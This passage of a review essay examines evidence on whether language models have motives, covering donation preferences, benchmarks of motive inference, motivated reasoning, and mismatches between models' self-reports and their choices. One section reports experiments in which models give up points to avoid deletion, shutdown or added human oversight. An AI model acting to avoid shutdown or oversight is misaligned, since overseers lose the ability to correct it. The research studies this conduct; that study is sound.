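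Five leading models, unnamed in the paper, compared 72 possible donation recipients in pairs, and their answers were used to rank the recipients. In separate conversations, the models were asked which of two recipients a user should give money to. Their preferences and their advice correlated at between 0.94 and 0.98. This is less impressive than it looks, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I support?" are almost the same question. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

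Refusals are better evidence because nobody asked for them. Models often declined to give advice about donations, so the researchers repeated each request up to 100 times until they got an answer. All five models needed more attempts for recipients they ranked lower, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. However, a model could both refuse and rank a recipient low because the recipient is controversial.

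To test whether preferences affected the quality of work, the researchers gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ test and told them that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest link, the correlation was 0.64 because accuracy rose fairly consistently with preference, but it rose only from 88.9 percent for the least preferred recipient to 89.5 percent for the most preferred.

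The researchers also gave the models longer tasks, including web research and security puzzles, in which the models could run programs and search the internet. On these tasks they compared only the five most and five least preferred recipients, and found no significant difference for any model. They caution that the test was too small to detect a slight effect. If Ackerman is right that effort makes little difference on tests with definite answers, the tasks may also have been poorly suited to detecting one.

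Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for why preferences showed in models' advice but hardly at all in their work. Training models to be helpful may suppress the preferences whenever a user needs a task done, in which case they could reappear if that training were weaker or the situation more ambiguous. Or the preferences may be associations learned from text, which are enough to rank charities but not to direct behaviour. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. On the fourth view, a model would have suppressed motives if the first explanation is right and no motives if the second is.

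Rankings can fail to predict not only effort but also choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard preference questionnaires with their choices in strategic games. The models appeared to care considerably more about their partner's payoff and about the environment in their answers than in their play.

### Caring about the work or about the prize

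These results are consistent with what Nahum and colleagues found when they kept the task the same, as Zhou and Ackerman did: prefixes meant to motivate the models didn't reliably improve their work. Nahum and colleagues also found that models did better on tasks they said motivated them more, which seems to conflict with these results, but that finding compares different tasks. In both studies, it was easier to make a model's work worse than to improve it. Calling a task meaningless lowered performance, as did a harmful outcome.

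A model could still care about its work without caring about what happens in the world afterwards. Developers train models by rewarding them for how they handle tasks, not for real outcomes such as the rescue of 60 strangers. If training produces motives at all, they may well be about writing, coding or being useful. Zhou and Ackerman's result isn't evidence against such motives, but Nahum and colleagues' correlations don't establish them either.

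The best evidence that a preferred outcome can increase effort comes from a small experiment in an appendix to *Value Leakage*. Betley and colleagues told three models to send bitcoin to a recipient using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. The recipients ranged from GiveWell, which recommends charities, to the Chinese Communist Party. In separate conversations, the models rated how much they would like each recipient to receive a donation.

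All three models tried harder for some recipients than for others. The correlation between how much a model liked a recipient and how often it tried was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude and Gemini were most persistent when they could choose the recipient, even though the researchers had also tested those recipients without offering a choice. When Gemini could choose, 68 percent of its attempts lasted until the researchers stopped them at 300 turns. Self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as a basic need, would lead us to expect people to persist more when they can choose, too.

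As in the writing competition, the task stayed the same and only the beneficiary changed, but here the model's preferences did predict its effort. One reason could be that the researchers measured persistence. Post-training trains models heavily to write well, but it may teach them less about how often to retry a failed payment, which leaves more room for preference. The models were also more advanced than those in the competition. Still, the experiment was exploratory and had fewer than 20 recipients, so the correlations are imprecise. A model might also give up early out of caution when the recipient is a political party. The researchers excluded outright refusals, but that would not remove half-hearted attempts made for the same reason.

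### What models will give up to avoid deletion

Strangers' lives and other people's charities may also be the wrong rewards to test, because a model that cares about anything might care about what happens to itself. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested this with a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and scores that many points. The prompt set the goal of scoring as many points as possible but attached a penalty to picking 3, such as deletion, shutdown, less computing power, restricted abilities or more human oversight. A sixth version instead offered the model free time to do as it pleased if it picked 2.

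The experiment varied the penalty or reward from 0 to 10, with 50 runs of each version at each level. A model that weighs points against deletion should pick 3 when the threat is small and stop picking it when the threat becomes large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this, switching about halfway up the scale. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the top score at the slightest threat of deletion but ignored every other threat. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not respond to any of the threats.

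Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models on six versions of the game, for a total of 48 cases. They found coherent trade-offs in five, three of which involved deletion. They classed 17 as weak and found no trade-off in the other 26. They concluded that current models lack unified preferences.

Some models responded more strongly than the counts indicate. A model's choices counted as coherent only if they moved in the same direction from each level to the next. GPT-4o went from one extreme to the other as the threat of deletion changed, but the researchers classed its response as weak because the change was uneven. At least eight of the 17 weak cases involved swings of more than 80 percentage points. Four of the eight models, three of them older, account for 22 of the 26 cases with no trade-off. Several of the other models clearly responded to threats, though less regularly than the theory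 requires.

It is harder to say whether the models cared about the threats. The points were worth nothing, and nobody was going to delete the model. The prompt also named maximising points as the goal, so a model that ignored a threat may simply have been following instructions. A model that avoided deletion might have wanted to keep scoring in later rounds. The researchers tried to rule this out by announcing that the round was the last, and the results didn't consistently fit that explanation. Picking a lower number also takes no more work than picking a higher one, so the game shows what a model will give up but doesn't measure how hard it will try.

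### Does a need require a body?

Even if a model worked hard to avoid deletion, some philosophers would deny that it had anything to lose. Their argument goes back to Hans Jonas's *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone continues to exist without doing anything, but an animal must constantly replace its matter through eating, breathing and repair, or it dies. Because it must act to exist, some things are good for it and others are bad. Jonas thought a machine was different because it exists whether or not it is running. It may steer towards a target, but in his view the purpose belongs to the people who built it.

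Enactivists, who understand the mind as the activity of a living body, developed the idea further. *Enaction for QBists* (2024) points out that a human body replaces about 330 billion cells a day. Because the body's goal is to keep remaking itself, its actions always have a purpose, and in that sense "the body cares". On this account a robot doesn't have a body, because it doesn't produce its own parts.

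The argument applies even more clearly to a language model. The numbers that make up a model are stored in a file, which stays the same however many people are using the model. Nothing the model writes preserves or repairs the file. If Jonas is right, a model in Mikaelson and colleagues' game could fully understand the word "deletion" and still have no need to avoid being deleted.

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio took a less strict position in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps conditions such as its temperature within the range it can survive. Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials that can be damaged, adding sensors that detect the damage, and giving the robots the job of keeping themselves intact. They thought such a machine, which would have to be vulnerable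 but not necessarily alive, might develop something like feelings, and with them its own source of motivation.

Researchers have already built simpler systems of this kind. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes a simulated robot with variables for hunger, thirst and curiosity, which learned made-up words that got a caregiver to meet its needs. The paper also discusses language-model agents playing *Among Us*, a game in which players can kill one another or vote one another out. It classes the existence of both the robot and these agents as only partly precarious. In the game, for example, elimination is just another move and does not limit the remaining life of the agent's body.

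Some robots learn to keep their internal variables within limits. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) accepts that these robots behave as if they knew what mattered to them, but argues that they can't recognise that anything is important. If that is right, adding a hunger variable to a language model would not be enough to make food matter to it.

Functionalists reply that something is a need because of the role it plays. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes accounts of this kind, in which autonomy comes from a system's ability to predict, control and regulate itself, whatever it is made of. Some enactivists partly agree, allowing for artificial forms of self-maintenance, while stricter ones insist on a living metabolism. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) accepts that an agent needs motivation in order to rank what it perceives as better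 or worse, but denies that this requires a living body.

Functionalists can also point to human motives that don't serve survival. People finish crosswords, and the martyrs Maslow describes gave up their lives for an ideal. If a motive can lead someone to die, keeping the body alive can't be what makes it a motive. Enactivists can answer that people also maintain a social and linguistic identity, which grows out of the living body, and that a martyr may die to preserve it. This explains how human motives arose, but it doesn't show that motives could not arise in another way.

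Functionalists have a difficulty too, because a thermostat regulates temperature and few people think it needs warmth. They can require more than regulation, such as flexible planning or a willingness to make sacrifices, but then they are again judging a system by what it does and how hard it tries.

Berg and Kaiser added pleasant or unpleasant patterns to OLMo-2-32B's activations without telling it what the change did, and gave it tools to apply or remove such changes. The model didn't tend to give itself pleasant states, but it regularly removed unpleasant ones. It did so more often the stronger they were, and significantly more often than it removed random changes of the same kind. A functionalist could see this as a simple form of self-regulation, but a strict enactivist would point out that leaving the unpleasant state in place would not have made the model's existence any less secure.

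## Does agreeing with most people show human-like reasoning?

The first view requires only that a model can work out what other people want. MotiveBench tests this by comparing a model's answers with consensus answers, the options that most human annotators chose. A high score shows that a model's answers match most people's, but not how the model reached them. A model trained on millions of stories may repeat the usual motive for an action without reasoning about the character.

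Individual people don't always agree with the majority. The agreement figures Yong and colleagues report imply that the average annotator sided with the majority on 76 to 93 percent of questions, depending on how often all five annotators agreed. GPT-4o chose the official answer on about 93 percent. The comparison is rough because the researchers corrected some questions after the annotators judged them. Still, GPT-4o seems to have matched the consensus at least as often as a typical annotator did.

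### Why step-by-step reasoning lowered scores

When Yong and colleagues told the models to reason step by step before answering, 26 of the 29 scored lower. Models with up to 34 billion parameters lost 6.9 points on average, and larger ones lost 3.1. GPT-4o fell from 80.9 to 76.3 percent on whole scenarios. It lost about 2 points on single questions, mostly when predicting behaviour, and less than one point when inferring motives.

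According to the researchers, this happens because people answer such questions by intuition. The consensus answer is sometimes the one that best fits the mood of the situation rather than the most logical one, and a model that weighs every option can end up rejecting it. In one of their examples, John, a music producer who has built his career on finding and mentoring new talent, offers to produce the first album of an unknown musician called Alex and rearranges his schedule to help. When GPT-4o answered directly, it said that John believed in Alex's potential, which is the official answer. When it reasoned first, it went back and forth between that answer and the option that John finds mentoring rewarding, then chose the latter because he had mentored new talent throughout his career.

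GPT-4o's second answer rested on evidence in the story, and John could easily have both motives. In that case, GPT-4o lost marks for noticing another good explanation. The lower score is still justified if most people would quickly settle on Alex's potential, because a model that reasons its way to something else is less like them. Yong and colleagues also cite research suggesting that step-by-step reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. But if people pass the test by giving the first answer that comes to mind, a text predictor might also pass it by giving the most common answer.

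Some of the losses may come from formatting errors. The instructions required the chosen letter to stand alone on the last line, and small models may have failed to do this after a long explanation. Reasoning also doesn't always lower scores. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, later scored a point higher than GPT-4o.

### Understanding motives or general ability

Yong and colleagues also compared the models' rankings on MotiveBench with their rankings on LiveBench, which tests six general abilities, including coding, mathematics and following instructions. The correlation averaged 0.82. Yong and colleagues describe the motive dimension as distinctive and say it offers insight that conventional tests overlook.

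A correlation of 0.82 means that about two-thirds of the variation in one ranking goes with variation in the other. The remaining third could partly reflect a separate skill, though some of it will be noise. Large models do better than small ones at almost everything, so almost any two tests will correlate when the models vary this much in size. Showing that MotiveBench measures something distinctive would require its correlation with the six abilities to be clearly lower than their correlations with one another. A more direct check would be whether models with equal general ability differ in how well they understand motives.

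Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B don't seem to have gained much from helping to draft the questions, since GPT-4o beat both. Qwen2.5 32B, which the paper doesn't name as a drafter, scored only 0.6 points below Qwen2.5 72B, though models from the same family may share tendencies.

A larger problem is that the consensus shows only which of six suggestions people like best, and models wrote the first drafts of all six. If you asked people why John was helping Alex and gave them no options, they might say something that isn't on the list.

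### When several motives can be right

MultivationBench, which Chung and colleagues published in July 2026, drops the assumption that each action has a single right motive. Its 1,000 picture stories contain 4,023 actions, with four questions about each action. Two questions use an expanded version of Maslow's list with eight needs, and two use Reiss's 16 desires. For each theory, the options in one question are textbook definitions, and the options in the other are possible motives described in terms of the story.

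The official answers can still be debatable. When Debbie first reaches for the phone at dinner, the official motive is curiosity. One of the options marked wrong is that she wants to check that nothing urgent or worrying has come up, which is a reason many people pick up a phone.

Three graduate students in computer science chose the official answers, after a researcher with a psychology background had taught them the categories. Chung and colleagues measured the students' agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 100 percent when they always agree. It ranged from 75 to 81 percent. Because kappa discounts agreement by chance, the students actually agreed on more of the answers than that. Three other students then took the test, and the majority vote among them is the human score:

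| Question type | Annotators' agreement (kappa, %) | Human exact match (%) | Best model's exact match (%) | Human F1 (%) | Best model's F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maslow, definitions | 81.0 | 70.6 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 63.3 |
| Maslow, in the story | 78.9 | 78.6 | 52.9 | 87.6 | 63.2 |
| Reiss, definitions | 74.9 | 60.7 | 38.3 | 74.2 | 48.3 |
| Reiss, in the story | 75.4 | 63.9 | 30.7 | 72.9 | 46.0 |

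People did much better than any model, so the official answers are not arbitrary. But even when three people voted, their answer differed from the official one on 21 to 39 percent of questions. The people who took the test also had similar backgrounds to those who set the answers, so people of other ages or professions might have agreed less with the official answers.

### Two scores and two rankings

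An example from the paper shows how the two scores work. A cowboy leads his friends into a forest while holding the reins of a spare horse. The official motives are love and belonging, because he is sharing an adventure with friends, and esteem, because he is leading them. Exact match gives credit only for ticking both and nothing else. F1 gives partial credit:

F1 = 2 × (right options ticked) / (right options + options ticked)

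A model that ticks only love and belonging scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. One that ticks love and belonging, esteem, and safety scores 2 × 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.8. Both score zero for exact match.

The cowboy is unusual, however, because only 6.8 percent of the actions have more than one official answer on Maslow's list, and only 9.4 percent on Reiss's. When there is one right answer, ticking it along with a wrong one still earns 0.67 on F1 but nothing on exact match. Ticking extra options is therefore a better strategy for F1 than for exact match. This helps explain why Grok-4.1-Fast had the best F1 overall, at 55.0 percent, but an exact match of only 31.9 percent. It ticked wrong options nearly three times as often as it missed right ones. Phi-4-multimodal, a small Microsoft model, had the best exact match, at 39.2 percent, with an F1 of 42.8 percent. We would expect scores that close together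 from a model that usually ticks one option.

So neither ranking clearly shows which model understands motives best. The low number of double answers is also hard to reconcile with Maslow's remark that a typical act has several motives. Either these stories are simpler than real life, or combining three people's judgements removed motives that only one of them saw.

Chung and colleagues also gave the models the stories as text, with captions in place of the pictures:

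| Model | Exact match with pictures (%) | Exact match without (%) | F1 with pictures (%) | F1 without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.9 | 30.6 | 55.0 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.7 | 13.6 | 53.7 | 49.2 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 23.5 | 53.1 | 52.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.3 | 8.5 | 49.2 | 46.5 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 39.2 | 5.9 | 42.8 | 36.9 |

The researchers conclude that text is often enough to find a plausible motive, and that pictures help to narrow it down. That may be right, but exact match almost certainly fell so far while F1 stayed so close because the models were selecting more options. Phi-4's drop from 39.2 to 5.9 percent therefore exaggerates how much worse it understood the stories.

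Grok and Gemini models had also helped to build this benchmark, and they scored higher than the others on average, by 5.9 points on exact match and 9.4 on F1. Chung and colleagues reasoned that if the two families benefited from having written the story-based options, their lead should be larger on those questions than on the ones with textbook definitions. On exact match, their lead differed by less than a point between the two kinds of question, which was not statistically significant. On F1, their lead was smaller on the story-based questions.

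### Do the models follow the story?

If a model were relying on typical motives, earlier events in the story shouldn't matter much. Chung and colleagues tested this with 150 actions, removing up to three earlier pictures and their text. Across five models, the average F1 fell only from 44.8 to 44.0 percent. Grok lost 3.4 points, but Phi-4 gained slightly. This fits with most of the models judging each action largely by itself. The evidence would be stronger if people had also taken the shortened version, because the earlier scenes may not have been needed to answer.

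In 70 percent of the 3,023 pairs of consecutive actions, the official motive changed under at least one of the two theories. No model answered all eight questions correctly for more than one of those 2,131 pairs, whereas Phi-4 did so for 5.5 percent of the pairs in which nothing changed. This doesn't show that models can't revise their view of a character, because the result is no worse than Phi-4's ordinary accuracy would predict. A model that got 39 percent of questions exactly right, with unrelated mistakes, would get all eight right only about 0.06 percent of the time, or roughly once in 2,131 pairs. Phi-4 may have done better on the unchanged pairs only because a model that is right once can give the same answer again.

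### A theory in place of a consensus

Researchers can also judge models against a theory of motivation. *PapersPlease* (Myung, Park and colleagues, 2025) had six models play an immigration inspector, as in the video game *Papers, Please*. Applicants without the right documents explain why they want to enter the country, and each story expresses one of Alderfer's three groups of needs. For example, a villager fleeing drought needs food (existence), another applicant wants to find a lost mentor (relatedness), and a programmer has been invited to speak at a technology summit (growth). The benchmark has 100 stories of each kind, and most of its 3,700 dilemmas repeat these stories with an added line about the applicant's gender, race or religion.

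Under the prompt's rules, letting people in without documents could have serious consequences, but the inspector could approve "a very limited number" on moral grounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected everyone. GPT-4o mini approved 99 percent of the applicants with existence needs, and Llama 3.1 8B approved more than 75 percent of every group. Four of the five models that let anyone in approved applicants with relatedness needs least often, although Alderfer's theory places those needs before growth.

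In another version, the models saw one applicant of each kind and could approve only one. GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-14B and Claude now mostly chose the person with existence needs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and the two Llama models spread their choices more evenly. Claude's refusals in the first version had therefore hidden a clear order of priority.

Myung and colleagues describe the models that favoured existence needs as closer to human expectations. But Alderfer's theory is about what people want for themselves, not whose needs an official should put first. A hungry person who wants food before friendship might still let a child join her mother ahead of a hungry adult. To learn whether the models decide as people do, researchers would have to ask people to judge the same applicants.

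Even then, matching people might not be desirable. Llama 4 Maverick approved fewer applicants when the story identified them as Black, Asian or Hindu. If human inspectors showed the same bias, it would make the model more human-like without making it better.

### Should a human-like model share human errors?

People also make mistakes because of what they want. Sports fans, for example, tend to overestimate their team's chances. This is wishful thinking, a form of motivated reasoning. In *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025) tested whether models imitate it. They had the model play a character and described an event, such as a draw from an urn, a hurricane, an American football game or a match of quidditch, the sport in Harry Potter. They gave the model a probability based on simulations, asked how likely the outcome was, and varied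 how good or bad the outcome would be for the character.

When told that a result had a 50 percent probability, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing a football fan, put it at 66.5 percent if it was very desirable and 40 percent if it was very undesirable. DeepSeek V3 gave 62.5 and 33 percent for quidditch. These were the only two clear cases of bias among four models and four kinds of event. None of the models showed the bias with the urn, although earlier studies had found it in people facing similarly abstract gambles.

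The researchers then repeated the urn test with more models. They told the models to consider human biases and let the character's emotions guide them, and added that the character felt really hopeful. Claude 3 Opus now gave 65.7 percent for the desirable draw and 35.5 percent for the undesirable one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 61.5 and 38.5 percent. But both models also went above 50 percent when the outcome made no difference to the character. The word "hopeful" therefore produced part of the effect that a desire would produce in a person.

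Findings on political motivated reasoning are similarly split. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four studies of people and found that what they call base models did not behave as people are expected to. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) report that models given a persona did. This fits the third view, in which the desire belongs to the character. That view explains less well why Claude Opus 4.6, which had no special role, adjusted its estimate of giraffes' spots to favour the good cause.

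A model can lean towards good outcomes without wishful thinking. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, the probability that it would fail. The two should add up to 100%. The researchers call 14 of the models optimistic because their totals were 4 to 17 points too high. They call Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 pessimistic because their totals were too low. When the scenario stated the probability, the models repeated it and the error disappeared.

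The measure also counts a model as an optimist if it gives success and failure a 60 percent chance each, even though it favours neither. A model that puts success at 80 percent and failure at 20 when the chances are even gets a perfect score. The measure therefore shows that the models' estimates are inconsistent, but not that they are biased towards the desired outcome. Wishful thinking should also be stronger when the outcome is your own, but in the two models for which Cho and Koshiyama checked, it made almost no difference whether the scenario was about "you", a friend or a stranger.

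Whether a model should make such errors depends on the task. A model advising a fan should predict that the fan will overrate the team, without overrating it too. This is motivational reasoning, and it is all the first view requires. But if the task is to answer as the fan would, an unbiased estimate is a wrong prediction. Most of the models in Yongsatianchot and Marsella's first experiment did not meet that standard.

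Disagreement between people matters for the same reason. Suppose 60 percent of people would do one thing and 40 percent another. A model that always predicts the majority choice will match the consensus, but a town simulated with it will be wrong about 40 percent of residents. The points that Yong and colleagues' annotators gave to each option record how opinion was split. Comparing a model's probabilities with that split would be a better test of whether it can simulate a population than comparing its answer with the winning option.

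### A test without an answer key

Even a model that reproduced the whole range of human answers might have memorised them. In *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the actions a model predicts from motives are consistent with the motives it infers from actions. The two should agree if they come from a single understanding of how motives lead to actions, even one unlike ours, so the test doesn't depend on what people would answer.

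In their main puzzle, John stands beside a closed box, about fifty steps from a covered basket. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The researchers varied what the containers held, what John believed they held and which fruit he liked. They then asked GPT-4o which container he would go to, and took the answer from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible word.

Suppose there are apples in the box and oranges in the basket, and John knows it. A model says he will go to the box 90 percent of the time if he likes only apples, and 20 percent of the time if he likes only oranges, because the box is closer. If the two tastes are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives the chance that he likes apples once we have seen him go to the box:

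0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82

The model should therefore answer about 82 percent when asked what John likes. If it answers 50 percent, its two answers rely on different assumptions about John.

In the first puzzle, GPT-4o's inferences did not correlate positively with the ones its own predictions implied. In a second puzzle, about someone choosing between two film screenings, the correlation was 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for both together. GPT-4o's answers differed between the two puzzles, although the logic was identical. On a more lenient check, 81 to 89 percent of its inferences in the film puzzle would have led to the observed action. This check is lenient because there were only two possible actions, and many combinations of beliefs and desires lead to each.

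Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill doesn't come from a causal model of other minds. The result for desires supports this conclusion less strongly than the others, since 0.57 is a moderate correlation. They tested only a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so newer models may do better. They did not have people solve these puzzles, and relied on earlier research for the claim that people's inferences are coherent.

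The same method could work for richer motives. MotiveBench asks models to infer behaviour from motives and motives from behaviour, but it uses different scenes for each, so a model's answers can't contradict one another. Researchers could instead use a single scene and ask how likely John the producer would be to rearrange his schedule if he believed in Alex, and how likely if he simply enjoyed mentoring. They could then ask which motive his behaviour suggests, and repeat the questions after changing a detail that makes the usual answer wrong. A model that had only learned typical answers might get many of the individual questions right, but its probabilities would be unlikely to stay consistent with one another as the story changed.

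## Do models' reports of what moves them match what they do?

Muchovej and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's answers about John were consistent with one another. Researchers can also ask a model what moves it, then compare its answer with its behaviour. The second view depends on this comparison because it requires a model's reports to match its behaviour.

People can report on themselves in several ways. A runner may claim a trait by agreeing with "I am self-disciplined" on a questionnaire. On Sunday she may state a preference in advance, saying she would rather run than swim the next day. On Monday she may give a reason for what she did, explaining that she ran to clear her head. She could be right about Monday's choice and wrong about her self-discipline. The evidence on models also differs a good deal between these kinds of report.

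### Traits in a questionnaire

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 post-trained models two standard questionnaires. One covers the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other covers self-regulation, or how well someone controls their behaviour to reach a goal. The models also did four tasks adapted from psychology:

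- In a card game, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them.
- In an association test, they matched words such as "good" and "bad" to two social groups, for example to White and Black names.
- In a quiz, they rated their confidence in each answer, then rated it again on review. This gave two measures of honesty: whether confidence matched accuracy, and whether it stayed the same.
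- In a test of sycophancy, they answered moral dilemmas, then answered them again after a user had expressed the opposite opinion.

Research on people suggests how the traits should relate to the tasks. For instance, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. In the models, only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Across all the links, significant or not, the direction matched in 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for the largest Qwen model. Only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance.

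These links may be weak partly because a single model's scores vary so little. In people, the links come from differences between individuals. One model's answers differ only because of the system prompt, the randomness setting and chance, so there is little variation in its scores that could correlate with its behaviour.

That objection doesn't apply to another experiment, in which Han and colleagues deliberately changed the trait. When they told models to be agreeable, the models described themselves as much more agreeable but didn't consistently give in to users more often. Giving models a persona with strong self-regulation also raised their questionnaire score, but it didn't reliably change how many cards they turned over.

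Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared more models and tested them on giving advice, a task closer to what chatbots do every day. They collected 260 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They dropped those that make no sense as advice, such as "I sweat when anxious", and rewrote the other 155 as tendencies in advising. For example, a statement about putting yourself in someone else's shoes became one about recommending that users do so. From these they produced 2,262 scenarios, each with one course of action that fits the statement and one that goes against it.

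Twenty-five models rated how much they agreed with the statements and, separately, advised users in the scenarios. All 25 rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 told the user to book it, while all ten people asked said to wait. The researchers compared self-reports with advice only on scenarios where fewer than 70 percent of people agreed, which excluded this one.

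The result for impulsiveness is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because a rating in the middle of a scale is not equivalent to favouring quick action in half of a set of scenarios. The scenarios are dilemmas on which people disagree, and someone who generally recommends thinking first could still favour acting quickly in many of them. Stronger evidence is that the models' self-ratings often failed to predict which of them would give more impulsive or more empathetic advice than the others. Erratic advice doesn't explain this failure, since a model's 20 answers to the same scenario agreed with one another more than 91 percent of the time on average, even when people were evenly split. The models therefore have steady tendencies that the questionnaires miss.

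According to Taubenfeld and colleagues, Shen and colleagues (2025) found similar discrepancies between the values models stated and the actions they chose across cultural settings.

### Preferences stated in advance

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, put 23 general questions about topics such as risk, fairness and morality to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each question in ten wordings, then gave the models specific scenarios in which they had to pick one of two options. They measured deviation, the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often it followed it. A model that endorses a principle in nine of the ten wordings and follows it in half the scenarios has a deviation of 0.4. The average was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 had a deviation of 1, meaning its choices always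 went against the principle it had endorsed.

However, some of these deviations aren't inconsistencies. One general question asks whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model imagines being Peter and chooses between Veronica, who earns more, and Flora, who is more attractive. A model could say yes to the general question and choose Veronica without contradicting itself, because the question was about people in general. Another question asks whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes, but its scenario requires the model to refer to a nurse as "she" or "he", with no neutral option. Gu and colleagues call the scenario answers revealed preferences, but choosing Veronica has no consequences, so the answers are stated preferences about more specific cases.

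Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared reports with decisions more precisely. They gave models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or another condition, and asked how likely the illness was. Separately, they asked the model to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. If *p* is the probability of illness, the three options have these expected costs:

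- diagnose the illness: (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm
- rule it out: *p* × cost of a missed illness
- defer: cost of deferring

Suppose a model puts the probability at 10 percent, and count a false alarm as 1. Diagnosing the illness then costs 0.9. If the model says that missing an illness is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, ruling it out costs 2, so the model should prefer to diagnose. If it keeps ruling the illness out in such cases, it is acting as though a missed illness were less than nine times as bad. The researchers found the costs that best explained each model's decisions, allowing for some randomness, and compared them with the costs the model reported. The table shows how many of the model's decisions each set of costs predicted:

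| Model | Costs reported for the task in general (%) | Costs reported for a specific case (%) | Costs fitted to the decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 28.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 57.9 | 74.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 60.4 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 32.4 | 73.1 |

The fitted costs have a built-in advantage because the researchers chose them to match these decisions, but the difference is still large for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1. It almost disappears for Llama, mainly because no set of costs explained Llama's decisions well. All the models tended to exaggerate how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm.

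The decisions were also easy to shift. In some of the medical problems, the models deferred almost every time, as though they assigned no cost to deferring. When the prompt included a model's own earlier probability estimate, the model deferred less often. Its implied costs changed even though it had learned nothing new about the patient, so no single report of those costs could have been accurate in both conditions.

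*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, mentioned earlier, compared how three open models from 2026 behaved in preference tests and strategic games. In 15 tests, the models chose between outcomes for themselves, another person and the environment. They also played three games of up to five rounds against a scripted partner whose strategy they knew. In one game, each token a player gave away returned less than one token to that player but more than one to the two players combined. In the tests, the models gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own, but in the games they gave it almost none. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because it remained in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for.

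The tests and the games both consisted of choices, and the tokens were worthless in both, so this isn't simply a contrast between what models say and what they do. The researchers described each game in only one way, and that wording may have encouraged the models to play for themselves. But a model's preferences in one game usually resembled its preferences in another more than they resembled its test results, particularly for the environment, which suggests the games measured something fairly stable.

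The same researchers also told the models what to value, and their results differ from Han and colleagues'. Across 23 personas, the instructed weights correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with those inferred from play. One likely reason is that these instructions named the outcomes at stake, such as the partner's earnings, whereas an instruction to be agreeable leaves the model to work out what agreeableness means in a moral dilemma. Even with these instructions, a persona that cared only about the environment, and so should have given it a weight of 1, gave it 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another.

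The choices in these three studies of preferences had no real consequences. The patients were hypothetical, and no choice led to a date with Flora. Nahum and colleagues came closer, because their models apparently expected to do the tasks they chose. Those models tended to choose tasks they had rated higher. Slama and colleagues had models carry out tasks and found that the models' preferences hardly affected the quality of their work.

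### Reasons when the true cause is known

To check whether a model's stated reason for a choice is accurate, researchers need to know what caused the choice. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore trained known preferences into two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom always made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, including size and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then trained the models on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights.

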